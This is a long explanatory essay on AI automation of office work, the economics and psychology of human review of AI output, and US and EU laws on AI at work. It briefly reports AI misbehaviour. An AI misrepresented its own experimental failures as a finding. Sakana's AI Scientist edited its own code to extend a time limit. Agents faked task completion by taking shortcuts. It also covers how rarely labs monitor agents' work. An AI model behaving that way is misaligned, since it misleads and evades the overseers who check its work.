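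### What the best models still do worse than staff

How soon the last human task is automated depends on how capable AI models are, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore tested models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff graded the results against the standards they apply to one another. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

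Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean AI could do 65 percent of the work. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A supervisor who didn't know how to run such an experiment could easily have approved the report.

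*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that a second round in November covered six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that again none met the standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's index of AI capabilities at the time, so even models at the top of a benchmark index could not take over the work of Epoch's staff.

The tests cover one small organisation whose work is unusually open-ended, so they probably understate what AI can do in an office that processes forms. They also show how suddenly AI can take over a task. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

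### Where the concern fits now

Insurance fits this pattern best. *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that employment at US insurers fell in November 2026 for the 13th month in a row. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts that month, their highest monthly total on record, Blumenfeld reports, and Allstate plans to reduce its staff as part of an AI efficiency project. Much insurance work consists of similar cases that arrive as documents, and the number of claims hardly depends on the cost of handling them. But the figures don't show how much of the decline AI caused, and the industry is still far from keeping only three of every 100 workers.

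Customer support has the same features. Salesforce has cut many support jobs, but Commonwealth Bank found it still needed 45 people it had planned to replace. Both sectors also employ many beginners, so the loss of entry-level jobs could have effects long after firms have made the savings.

The technology industry had announced 178,450 job cuts by November, more than any other industry. It is harder to tell whether it is cutting down to small supervising staffs, because software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cheaper software may bring in more customers. Procter & Gamble's plan would keep 70 to 80 percent of its product-supply workforce in 2030. In health care, the November cuts were largely a response to changes in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Bedside jobs, like research jobs at Epoch, still include much work that AI does badly or can't do.

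## Does a required human reviewer do real work?

When a firm cuts a department to a few supervisors, a human review rule protects the public only if those supervisors still catch mistakes. Their role may become a token one even if the firm wants careful checks, because reviewers find fewer errors as AI systems improve and so have less reason to look closely at the next case.

### Why better AI makes checking more expensive

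An employer can't see how hard a reviewer is thinking, so it usually rewards something it can see, such as correct output. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything earns almost as much as one who checks. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, a US business school, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

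A simplified version shows how high. Suppose the insurer pays a supervisor a bonus for each claim that turns out to be correct. Checking a claim takes effort that she values at *e*. The AI errs with probability *p*, and a check catches a share *d* of its errors. If she approves a claim without looking, it is correct with probability 1 − *p*. If she checks, the probability is 1 − *p* + *pd*. Checking raises her chance of the bonus by only *pd*, so it is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least

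*e*/(*pd*).

If a check costs the reviewer $1 of effort and catches 90 percent of errors, the insurer must pay her a large enough bonus for each correct claim to make checking worth her effort. That bonus is about $11 when the AI errs in 10 percent of claims, $111 at 1 percent and $1,111 at 0.1 percent. The insurer would owe it on almost every claim, because almost every claim is correct.

The check may still be worth making. If a wrong claim costs the insurer $5,000 and the error rate is 0.1 percent, each check avoids an expected loss of $4.50 for $1 of effort. But no insurer would pay a $1,111 bonus to avoid that loss.

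*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result. If pay rises in proportion to correct output, the pay needed to keep reviewers checking grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for reaching an accuracy target, may slow this growth but can't stop it. Inspecting a random sample of finished work doesn't help either, because errors are as rare in the sample as in the rest of the work.

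These results assume that an employer can reward reviewers but can't fine them. Suppose the insurer charges the supervisor $1,111 for each wrong claim she approves. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the fines would average $1.11 per claim if she never checked and 11 cents if she always did. That difference of about $1 is just enough to make checking worthwhile for her. The insurer could then get careful review for about $1.11 a claim, which makes fines a tempting substitute for rewards. But even a careful supervisor would miss an error in one claim out of 10,000 and owe $1,111 for it.

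According to Wharton's account of the research, a firm that faces the paradox may limit its use of AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. A rule requiring human review forbids the firm to rely on AI alone, but the firm can still pay someone for little more than a signature. The formula leaves out conscience and professional pride, which lead many people to check even when they have no financial reason to. Experiments would be needed to show how long these motives last when nearly every check finds nothing.

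### Wrong advice accepted and good advice ignored

Effort alone can lead a sensible person to accept an answer that is worse than their own. In a model by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a person accepts the AI's answer whenever

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*),

where *P* is the chance of being right, *λ* is the effort of solving the case unaided, *γ* is the reward for a right answer and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort is worth $1 and the reward and penalty add up to $10, a reviewer who would be right 85 percent of the time will accept any system that is right at least 75 percent of the time.

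Holstein and colleagues tested whether different pay would change this behaviour. They gave 180 online workers five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, the workers saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and then either accepted the answer or solved the image themselves. Each of three groups of 60 had a different pay scheme with the same maximum:

| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Correct answers | Images completed |
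| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for any correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Smaller reward, plus a bonus for solving any image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Smaller reward, plus a bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonus for solving any image made people look more independent than they were, because many chose to "solve" an image and then entered the answer the AI had just given them. The targeted bonus worked better, raising accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 percent on images where people tend to beat the AI. But people in this group worked more slowly and gave roughly 15.4 correct answers each in the five minutes, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay. An employer who wants this kind of care would therefore need more reviewers.

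Professionals also rely too much on AI, though online workers who earn pennies per image might care less. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, recruiters who had a better AI system read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose system was deliberately flawed.

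People can also trust AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people tried less hard when the AI was confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight. A major reason was that they were overconfident in their own judgement. A reviewer can therefore put less effort into checking and still overrule the AI when it is right.

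### When a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54.

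One of the experiments shows both patterns. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the AI alone 73 percent, but people using the AI were right only 69 percent of the time. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they examined, the person made the final decision, as a human review rule often requires.

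Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so some of the data may be wrong. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely separate sets of studies.

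This supports Lobel's argument that legislators should compare the person with the machine before requiring a human reviewer. It also means that a useful review rule can become harmful as AI improves, if the reviewer can overrule the system. However, the averages cover many kinds of task and may not apply to a particular job.

Results also depend on how people and machines work together. They were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, although this comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that in a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases, combined diagnoses from doctors and AI models were the most accurate. The doctors made their diagnoses without the models' help, so they did not copy the models' mistakes.

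### What months of supervision do to a supervisor

Most experiments last minutes or hours, but a supervisor may approve an AI system's work for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who stop doing a task lose the skill they need to judge it, and beginners may never acquire it. Repeated requests for permission also cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that operators get the least practice for the rare emergencies when they are needed most.

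Mitchell and colleagues describe how experienced programmers look for shortcuts when they supervise coding agents. Some trust that an agent will follow its plan, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. A further prediction is that if developers train the next system on people's approvals, the training may favour confident summaries that a tired reviewer will accept. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is early and partly self-reported.

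Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives the user results to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act. This difference matters most when the agent takes many steps that the user doesn't see.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) studied this problem in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. An agent could appear to finish a task when it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh conclude that a supervisor needs to see what the system is doing, in addition to having knowledge and control. They give the example of Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", which ran into a time limit during testing and tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making its experiment faster. A reviewer who saw only the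 final result might never learn of this, and examining the steps as well could take much longer than reading the answer.

### Thin review in practice

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal records that ProPublica examined, doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. The doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files, which a former Cigna doctor said took "all of 10 seconds" for 50 claims.

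The software was an older matching system, not modern AI, so the case shows that review can become a mere signature even with simple tools. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80 percent of appealed rejections were overturned. The share of all rejections that were wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal, so appeals would have revealed few of its mistakes.

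At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 rejections over two months took 100 hours, less than a third of one doctor's working time in that period. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 72 full-time doctors. Alan Muney, who helped create the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. The law required a doctor but did not make Cigna pay for enough of the doctor's time.

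A court can refuse to count such a review. Uber deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and the drivers sued under the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Uber maintained that a risk team in Krakow had investigated each case. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that nobody had spoken to the drivers, and that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had no examples of the team changing a decision after talking to a driver. The court found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". It treated the decisions as solely automated and overturned the lower court on this point, according to Fountain Court, a group of London barristers.

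The ruling narrows the loophole created by the word "solely", because a perfunctory approval no longer guarantees that a firm escapes the restriction. It also put the burden on Uber to show what its staff had done. But the drivers had to go to court after losing their work, and the court's order gave them access to their data without restoring their accounts. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

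The companies that build AI have far more output to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that people review less than 0.01 percent of what AI agents do inside these companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts of agents' work, about 100,000 a week. People read about 50 of those, or at most one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitoring escalates between one and ten of every 100,000 internal coding sessions for review.

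Even with these shares, the reviewers' jobs aren't token ones, since someone who reads 50 transcripts a week can read them carefully. But safety then depends mostly on whether the automated monitors choose the right 50. If each transcript took ten minutes, reading everything the monitors flag would take about 420 full-time people, and reading 1 percent of all transcripts would take at least 2,000. Each check also slows the work. Anthropic has reported that its AI sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, so the company has a strong reason to ask for less input.

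### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who can't prevent errors can still take the blame for them. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, the reviewer protects the company behind the system, because the public and the courts look first at whoever was nearest when the system failed.

Suppose one of the insurer's three supervisors has to approve 33 claims an hour, or 264 in an eight-hour day. If the AI errs in 1 percent of them and she catches half of the errors, she still approves about 330 wrong claims in a working year of 250 days. Someone who later opens one of those files could mistake the error for carelessness, but the insurer gave her less than two minutes for each claim and keeps the savings.

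Passi and Singh also call someone in this position a "liability sponge." The earlier calculation about fines partly explains why employers find this arrangement attractive. Blaming a reviewer costs a firm much less than paying her a bonus, and it may even make her more careful if she has the time and knowledge to act. If she has neither, it only shifts the consequences of the firm's choices onto her.

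### What makes review real, and how many people it takes

To keep reviewers from simply following the AI, a firm can have them record their own judgement first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. The medical study also suggests that independent opinions are valuable. A duty to corroborate the AI's output with other evidence, as in California's SB 947, has a similar aim. But a reviewer who judges independently has to do most of the original job, so a firm could reserve this for a sample of cases, or for those where a mistake would do the most harm.

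A firm can test whether a supervisor is really checking by planting known errors, which is much cheaper and also offers a way out of the contracting paradox. Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for each planted error that a reviewer catches. If 5 percent of claims contain a planted error and a check catches 90 percent of those errors, a bonus of about $22 makes a $1 check worthwhile for the reviewer. Because the insurer pays the bonus only for planted errors, it costs an average of about $1 per claim however rarely the AI errs. The proof depends on reviewers being unable to tell planted errors from real ones. A firm can reuse AI mistakes that people have already corrected, which are realistic but limited in number. It must also keep any planted errors that reviewers miss from reaching customers.

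The evidence for minimum review times and caseload caps is less direct. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Like the Cigna case, this shows that people can't review properly in too little time, but it doesn't show that they will if given more, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get faster while approval rates stay the same. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the work. A minimum review time therefore works best together with planted errors, which test whether the reviewer used the time.

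Reviewers also need to find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found tentative signs that people and AI performed better together when people learned the outcomes of their decisions. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint results when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. An insurer could provide such feedback by investigating a sample of old claims. Practice without AI may help preserve skill, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work, breaks and rotation between tasks.

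None of this can affect the outcome unless the reviewer has the authority to refuse. The bird and hotel-review results suggest that this authority improves decisions when reviewers know more than the machine and can worsen them when they don't. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore choose reviewers for their expertise, drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and exclude anyone who benefits from an approval. Refusals also create work, because someone has to handle each refused case.

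The case for protecting reviewers from liability is mostly theoretical. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a person who buys an AI system, uses its predictions and may harm someone else. If she judges the system's accuracy correctly, the best rule is for her to bear all the liability. If she overestimates its accuracy, shifting some liability to the manufacturer can be better, and often gives the manufacturer more reason to choose the right level of accuracy. Under some conditions, the shift also makes her try harder. This user is more like a doctor with her own practice than an employee. The case for protecting an employee is stronger because the employer chooses both the system and the caseload. But an employee should still be held responsible for approving claims she never opened when she had time to read them.

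The invented insurer shows how much labour these measures would require. It receives 100 claims an hour, each of which used to take a handler an hour:

| What the insurer requires | Reviewers needed |
| --- | --- |
| Approval of every claim in under two minutes | 3 |
| Independent judgement on one claim in ten, with no review of the rest | 10 |
| Ten minutes for every claim | 17 |
| Ten minutes, plus five planted errors per 100 claims | 18 |
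| Ten minutes, with a fifth of each reviewer's day spent handling claims without AI | 20 |
| Ten minutes, plus a full hour for the 5 percent of claims that reviewers refuse | 22 |
| No more than 30 claims per reviewer in an eight-hour day | 27 |
| Independent judgement on every claim | 100 |

Protection from liability adds no reviewers directly, although an insurer that had to pay for its own mistakes might decide to hire some. If the insurer combined ten-minute reviews, planted errors and a full hour for each refused claim, it would need 23 people. They and the AI system would cost $3.18 million a year, compared with $1.98 million for the three signatories and the AI, and $6.0 million for the original 100 handlers. The insurer would still save money by automating, and 77 of the 100 jobs would disappear. Independent judgement on every claim would keep all 100 jobs but raise the total cost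 to $7.8 million, so the insurer would have little reason to buy the AI unless it prevented enough mistakes to pay for itself.

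## What laws on AI at work require, and how many jobs they protect

Careful review by 23 people would cost the insurer $1.2 million a year more than using three signatories, so it is unlikely to choose careful review unless a law requires it, and few laws do. In the United States, most rules specific to AI at work come from the states. They range from requiring an extra line on a layoff notice to banning AI from a specific task, and most would let the insurer cut its handlers from 100 to three.

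### Layoff notices that mention AI

The mildest rules only require a firm to disclose that AI is behind its layoffs. New York asks about this on its layoff notices, and Giella reports that no firm has admitted it there, although employers across the country publicly attributed more than 140,000 job cuts to AI in 2026. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts those announcements, suggested in Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) that companies may become more willing to cite AI as they try to justify their technology spending to shareholders. But they can do that in a press release without reporting it to the labour department.

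California's rules are more detailed. An older state law requires 60 days' notice when an employer dismisses 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75 employees. SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds to that law. If AI or other automation caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must also give the number, occupation and location of the jobs lost to the technology, the tasks it will take over, and the type of system. The state's Employment Development Department must publish summaries. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), sets no start date. Giella gives July 2027, but KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) gives 1 January 2027, when most California laws without a specified date take effect.

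The insurer could dismiss 97 handlers at once, but it would have to file this notice 60 days beforehand. It might avoid the notice by dismissing 49 people in one month and the other 48 over 30 days later, since neither group would reach 50, although a court might decide that it had split the dismissals to avoid the rule. It could also attribute the cuts to a reorganisation, because the employer is the first to judge whether AI was a substantial cause. The civil penalty for failing to give notice is at most $500 a day, or $30,000 for the full 60 days, on top of any back pay.

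SB 951 began as a much stronger bill. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the earliest version would have required employers to give 90 days' notice whenever automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce. Employers with more than 100 workers would have had to give displaced staff first claim on other openings. During the notice period, an employer would have needed a good reason to discharge them. The bill would also have required notice when a firm permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI.

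Legislators removed all of this. They kept a definition of such a hiring stop, but only for a report on AI and hiring that the department must give them by January 2028. An insurer that doesn't replace any of the claims handlers who leave therefore doesn't have to file anything.

Connecticut adopted a rule of this kind in June 2026, after New York but before California. The same law, which took effect in October, also requires employers to tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. In Congress, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. According to Giella, the bill would make companies and federal agencies tell the Department of Labor about layoffs related to AI, and the department would publish a report on them. It would extend the question to every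 state but would still rely on employers' own answers.

An analysis of SB 951 for the California State Assembly justified the bill on the modest ground that policymakers lack reliable data on when and where AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. Another source of such data is a new state tracker, described by KQED, that follows unemployment claims from the jobs most exposed to AI. It has shown no statewide surge in those claims. The tracker can't prove what caused a particular layoff, but it doesn't rely on employers to be candid.

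### Four kinds of human review

Human review rules ask for more than information. Khan sorts the American ones into four classes:

| Class | What the rule requires | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple human review | A person takes some part in the decision | Virginia's 2025 law on criminal justice decisions |
| Worker in command | The worker can reject, change or override the output | The federal Right to Override Act, a 2025 bill for health workers |
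| More weight for human evaluation | The reviewer investigates independently of the system | A 2026 Washington bill on school discipline |
| Protected functions | People perform certain named tasks | Texas's 2025 law on refusing health benefits; a 2026 Illinois bill on nursing |

The wording varies widely within each class. Virginia requires "human involvement", which could mean almost anything, and a 2025 Kentucky law makes human involvement depend on how risky the decision is. A 2026 Washington law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health benefit. Cigna's doctors worked under state rules of this type and spent 1.2 seconds on each denial.

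If the first two classes of law applied to claims handling, the insurer could still keep only three people. It could involve them in every claim and give them full power to override the system, but they would have less than two minutes per claim. A duty to investigate independently would be much more demanding, because judging every claim independently takes all 100 handlers. But the bills in that class apply to decisions about a worker's job or a pupil's punishment. None of Khan's examples applies the duty to the ordinary work a firm sells, where most of the jobs are.

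### California's rule on automated dismissals

California's best-known human review rule, SB 947, covers dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025. According to HR Dive, SB 7 would have made employers tell workers in advance about automated decision systems and notify anyone whose dismissal or discipline was decided primarily by such a system. Newsom objected in his veto message that the notice requirements were unfocused and would apply to businesses that used even innocuous tools. SB 947 does not require advance notice.

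From 1 July 2027, an employer in California may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, it must have a person corroborate the decision, tell the worker in writing that it has done so, and describe the worker's own data on request. The employer may not use an output that that person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

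The version of the bill that Khan described required reviewers to compile their own evidence. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), is weaker because it lets them corroborate the software's output with the data that produced it. Suppose software recommends dismissing a claims handler because she closed a fifth fewer claims than her colleagues. A manager can confirm the recommendation by checking that number against the same records, without asking whether she had the hardest cases. This might catch a faulty calculation but not a bad measure of her work. The manager may also consult her evaluations or interview witnesses, but doesn't have to.

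The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, but they can also ask a court for punitive damages. Once they show that a system was used to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Putting the burden of proof on the employer helps, as it did in the Uber case, because only the employer knows what its reviewers did. A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and gives workers its own protections against algorithmic management.

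None of this would stop the insurer from closing 97 posts. Its claims system doesn't decide whom to dismiss, so SB 947 doesn't apply if managers close the posts themselves. The bill would apply if software chose the three people who stay. Managers would then have to confirm 97 recommendations, which would take about 16 hours at ten minutes each. If they skipped this step, the civil penalties would total $48,500, less than the insurer saves from five days of automation.

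The law therefore affects how employers choose whom to dismiss, but not how many jobs they eliminate. Kobie (2026) notes in *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* that Californians can still lose a job to AI, as long as a person makes the decision to fire them. Dismissal protection rules determine whether replacement by AI is a lawful reason to dismiss someone, and courts in China have already ruled on this question.

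### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how high-risk AI systems operate, regardless of how they affect staffing. From December 2027, in the sectors that matter most to employment, these systems must allow the people who oversee them to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output, and stop the system.

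Kandasamy (2026) objects in *The Human Utility Factor* that these five abilities are all qualitative, so an auditor has no figure to check them against. The paper compares 32 laws, standards and company policies on AI and finds that none sets an enforceable numerical limit on the harm automation may do to the wider economy. Fines under the AI Act can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but a firm could eliminate thousands of jobs and still meet every requirement of the Act.

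The Act may not cover the insurer's claims system. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that decides on hiring or dismissal and software that sets prices for life and health insurance, but not software that settles claims for burst pipes. If Article 14 did apply, the insurer would need competent supervisors with the authority to intervene. Three people who each reviewed a small sample of claims might satisfy a regulator, whereas spending ten minutes on every claim would take 17 people. Article 14 does not specify whether effective oversight requires reviewing every claim or only a sample.

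Kandasamy would fill the gap with a national index that combines people's control over their lives, their wellbeing and economic stability. A government could use the index to calculate limits on automation. A finance ministry could also use it as a warning, but not to determine how many claims handlers a particular insurer should keep. The index could also reward the wrong policy. In Kandasamy's own simulation, AI agents trained to maximise their scores settled on heavy automation with little redistribution, which satisfied the index even though it was the kind of outcome the index was meant to prevent.

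### Laws that reserve work for people

Replacement bans look like the strongest protection, and California adopted two for teaching in 2026. AB 2148, which Newsom signed on 30 June, requires the staff and contractors of public schools to be natural persons. CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026) lists teachers, principals, counsellors, nurses and social workers among those covered. In August he signed SB 928, which does the same for professors, lecturers, librarians, counsellors and coaches at California State University. It also requires the instructor of record for each course to be a person who meets the university's rules for faculty. Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced* notes that California passed similar laws for community colleges in 2024 and 2025.

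SB 928 sets no limit on how many students an instructor may have, and the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026), expressly allows employees to use AI tools. Suppose a campus teaches statistics to 3,000 students in 100 classes of 30. It could merge these into three classes of 1,000, have AI tutor the students and mark their work, and name three professors as instructors of record. SB 928 wouldn't prevent this, though a union contract that limited class sizes might.

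SB 928 also had little to prevent when it passed. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* reports that there were few examples of the university trying to replace faculty with AI. The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to none, and it did not have to go to a fiscal committee, which suggests that legislators expected it to cost very little. A law that forced the university to employ more teachers than it wanted would have cost a good deal. Still, it makes some sense to pass a ban before anyone has a strong interest in breaking it, and the law may become more useful as AI tutors improve.

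The school law, AB 2148, lost most of its original content before it passed. EdSource's *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students* (2026) reports that the bill first proposed sweeping restrictions on AI and other technology in schools and colleges. It would have stopped employers from requiring staff to use educational technology or from basing employment decisions on AI-generated information. Legislators narrowed it because of concerns about how schools would carry it out.

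*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes other rules for professional work in the package that Newsom signed on 30 September. Doctors and other licensed providers can use their own judgement when an AI tool plays a part in a patient's care. In Khan's terms this puts the worker in command, but it doesn't oblige a hospital to employ anyone. Lawyers may not "fully" hand over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. The word "fully" could become a loophole much like "solely" in European data protection law. A lawyer who reads and corrects an AI draft has not fully handed over the work, so a law firm could comply with far fewer junior lawyers.

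Illinois and Rhode Island reserve therapy for people. A 2025 Illinois law allows only licensed therapists to provide it, limits how they can use AI, and carries fines of up to $10,000 per violation, Bloomberg Government reports. Rhode Island's 2026 law lets AI support mental health care but not replace therapeutic functions, according to Khan. These laws probably protect jobs better than the teaching laws do, because a therapist can see only so many clients a day. If demand doubles, clinics need roughly twice as many therapists. But the laws can't make anyone pay for a session, and people who can't afford one may turn to a general chatbot.

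The insurer would have the most trouble with a rule like the one in Texas, which, according to Khan, prohibits using algorithms to deny health benefits. If the same rule covered the insurer's claims and the insurer refused ten in every 100, the AI system could pay the other 90, but people would have to decide the ten. That would take ten handlers at the old pace of one claim an hour. The insurer could need fewer handlers if it told them to hurry or if it refused fewer claims, which policyholders might welcome.

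### Notice, retraining and subsidies

Another approach allows automation but makes employers help workers who are displaced. Minnesota's HF4369, a bill introduced in March 2026, would require employers to give 90 days' notice before deploying technology that could displace jobs, followed by a transitional period of employment in which workers could learn new skills. HR Dive reports that an employer who broke the rule would lose access to state contracts and could be fined up to $10,000 per employee. The bill's sponsor, Representative David Gottfried, hopes training will help people move to other jobs with the same employer or elsewhere.

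The insurer could comply and still end up with three handlers. If giving notice delayed its system by 90 days, it would lose about $991,000 in savings. If it ignored the law, it would be fined at most $970,000 for 97 people, so the fine alone would give it no reason to obey. Losing state contracts would deter only an insurer that had them. An insurer that planned ahead could give notice while still testing the system and lose almost nothing by obeying.

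Subsidies instead pay firms to employ people. In 2024 the California Senate passed SB 1327, which would have given news organisations a tax credit for employing journalists, funded by a fee on large technology platforms, but the bill did not become law. Bloomberg Government describes New Jersey proposals to reward businesses that hire workers displaced by automation. Such rewards might help the insurer's former handlers, but they wouldn't affect the decision to dismiss them.

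To change that decision, the subsidy would have to cover the difference between a handler's pay and the cost of the system:

$60,000 − $18,000 = $42,000 a year.

For 97 handlers, this would cost the state about $4.07 million a year, or $5.24 million if the price of the AI system fell to $6,000. The state would also need to check that the handlers did something useful, because it would pay the same credit for a token role as for a real one. A subsidy is easier to justify for local journalists, whose reporting benefits people who never buy the paper. It's hard to find a similar benefit in having a person process an ordinary claim when software can do it equally well.

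Niloy Ray, a lawyer who advises employers, told Bloomberg Government that incentives are likely to work better than bans. He points out that the car put New York's horse-drawn carriage drivers out of work but created the job of taxi driver. This supports training people for new work, which Utah and Ohio have funded on a small scale, but not paying firms to keep their old jobs.

### Vetoes and federal limits on state law

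Unions asked California governor Gavin Newsom to sign nine AI bills in 2026 and warned that his choices would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Lorena Gonzalez of the state's labour federation welcomed the result but said there was more to do on health care and human oversight. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a new governor will decide on any later bills.

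So far, rules on notice and on how decisions are handled have been much easier to enact than rules that require private firms to keep people in particular jobs. Governors in California and Colorado vetoed measures to keep human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles. Newsom, California's governor, argued that state regulators already had the authority they needed over driverless trucks. He also vetoed a bill that would have discouraged automation at the state's ports. SB 951 and AB 2148 became law only after legislators removed their most demanding parts.

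The federal government could weaken even those. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but efforts to limit state AI laws continued. In October, Bloomberg Government reported that the Trump administration had threatened to cut funding to states whose AI rules could stifle innovation. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Laws that don't mention AI, such as limits on class sizes or on claims per handler, might be safer from such challenges.

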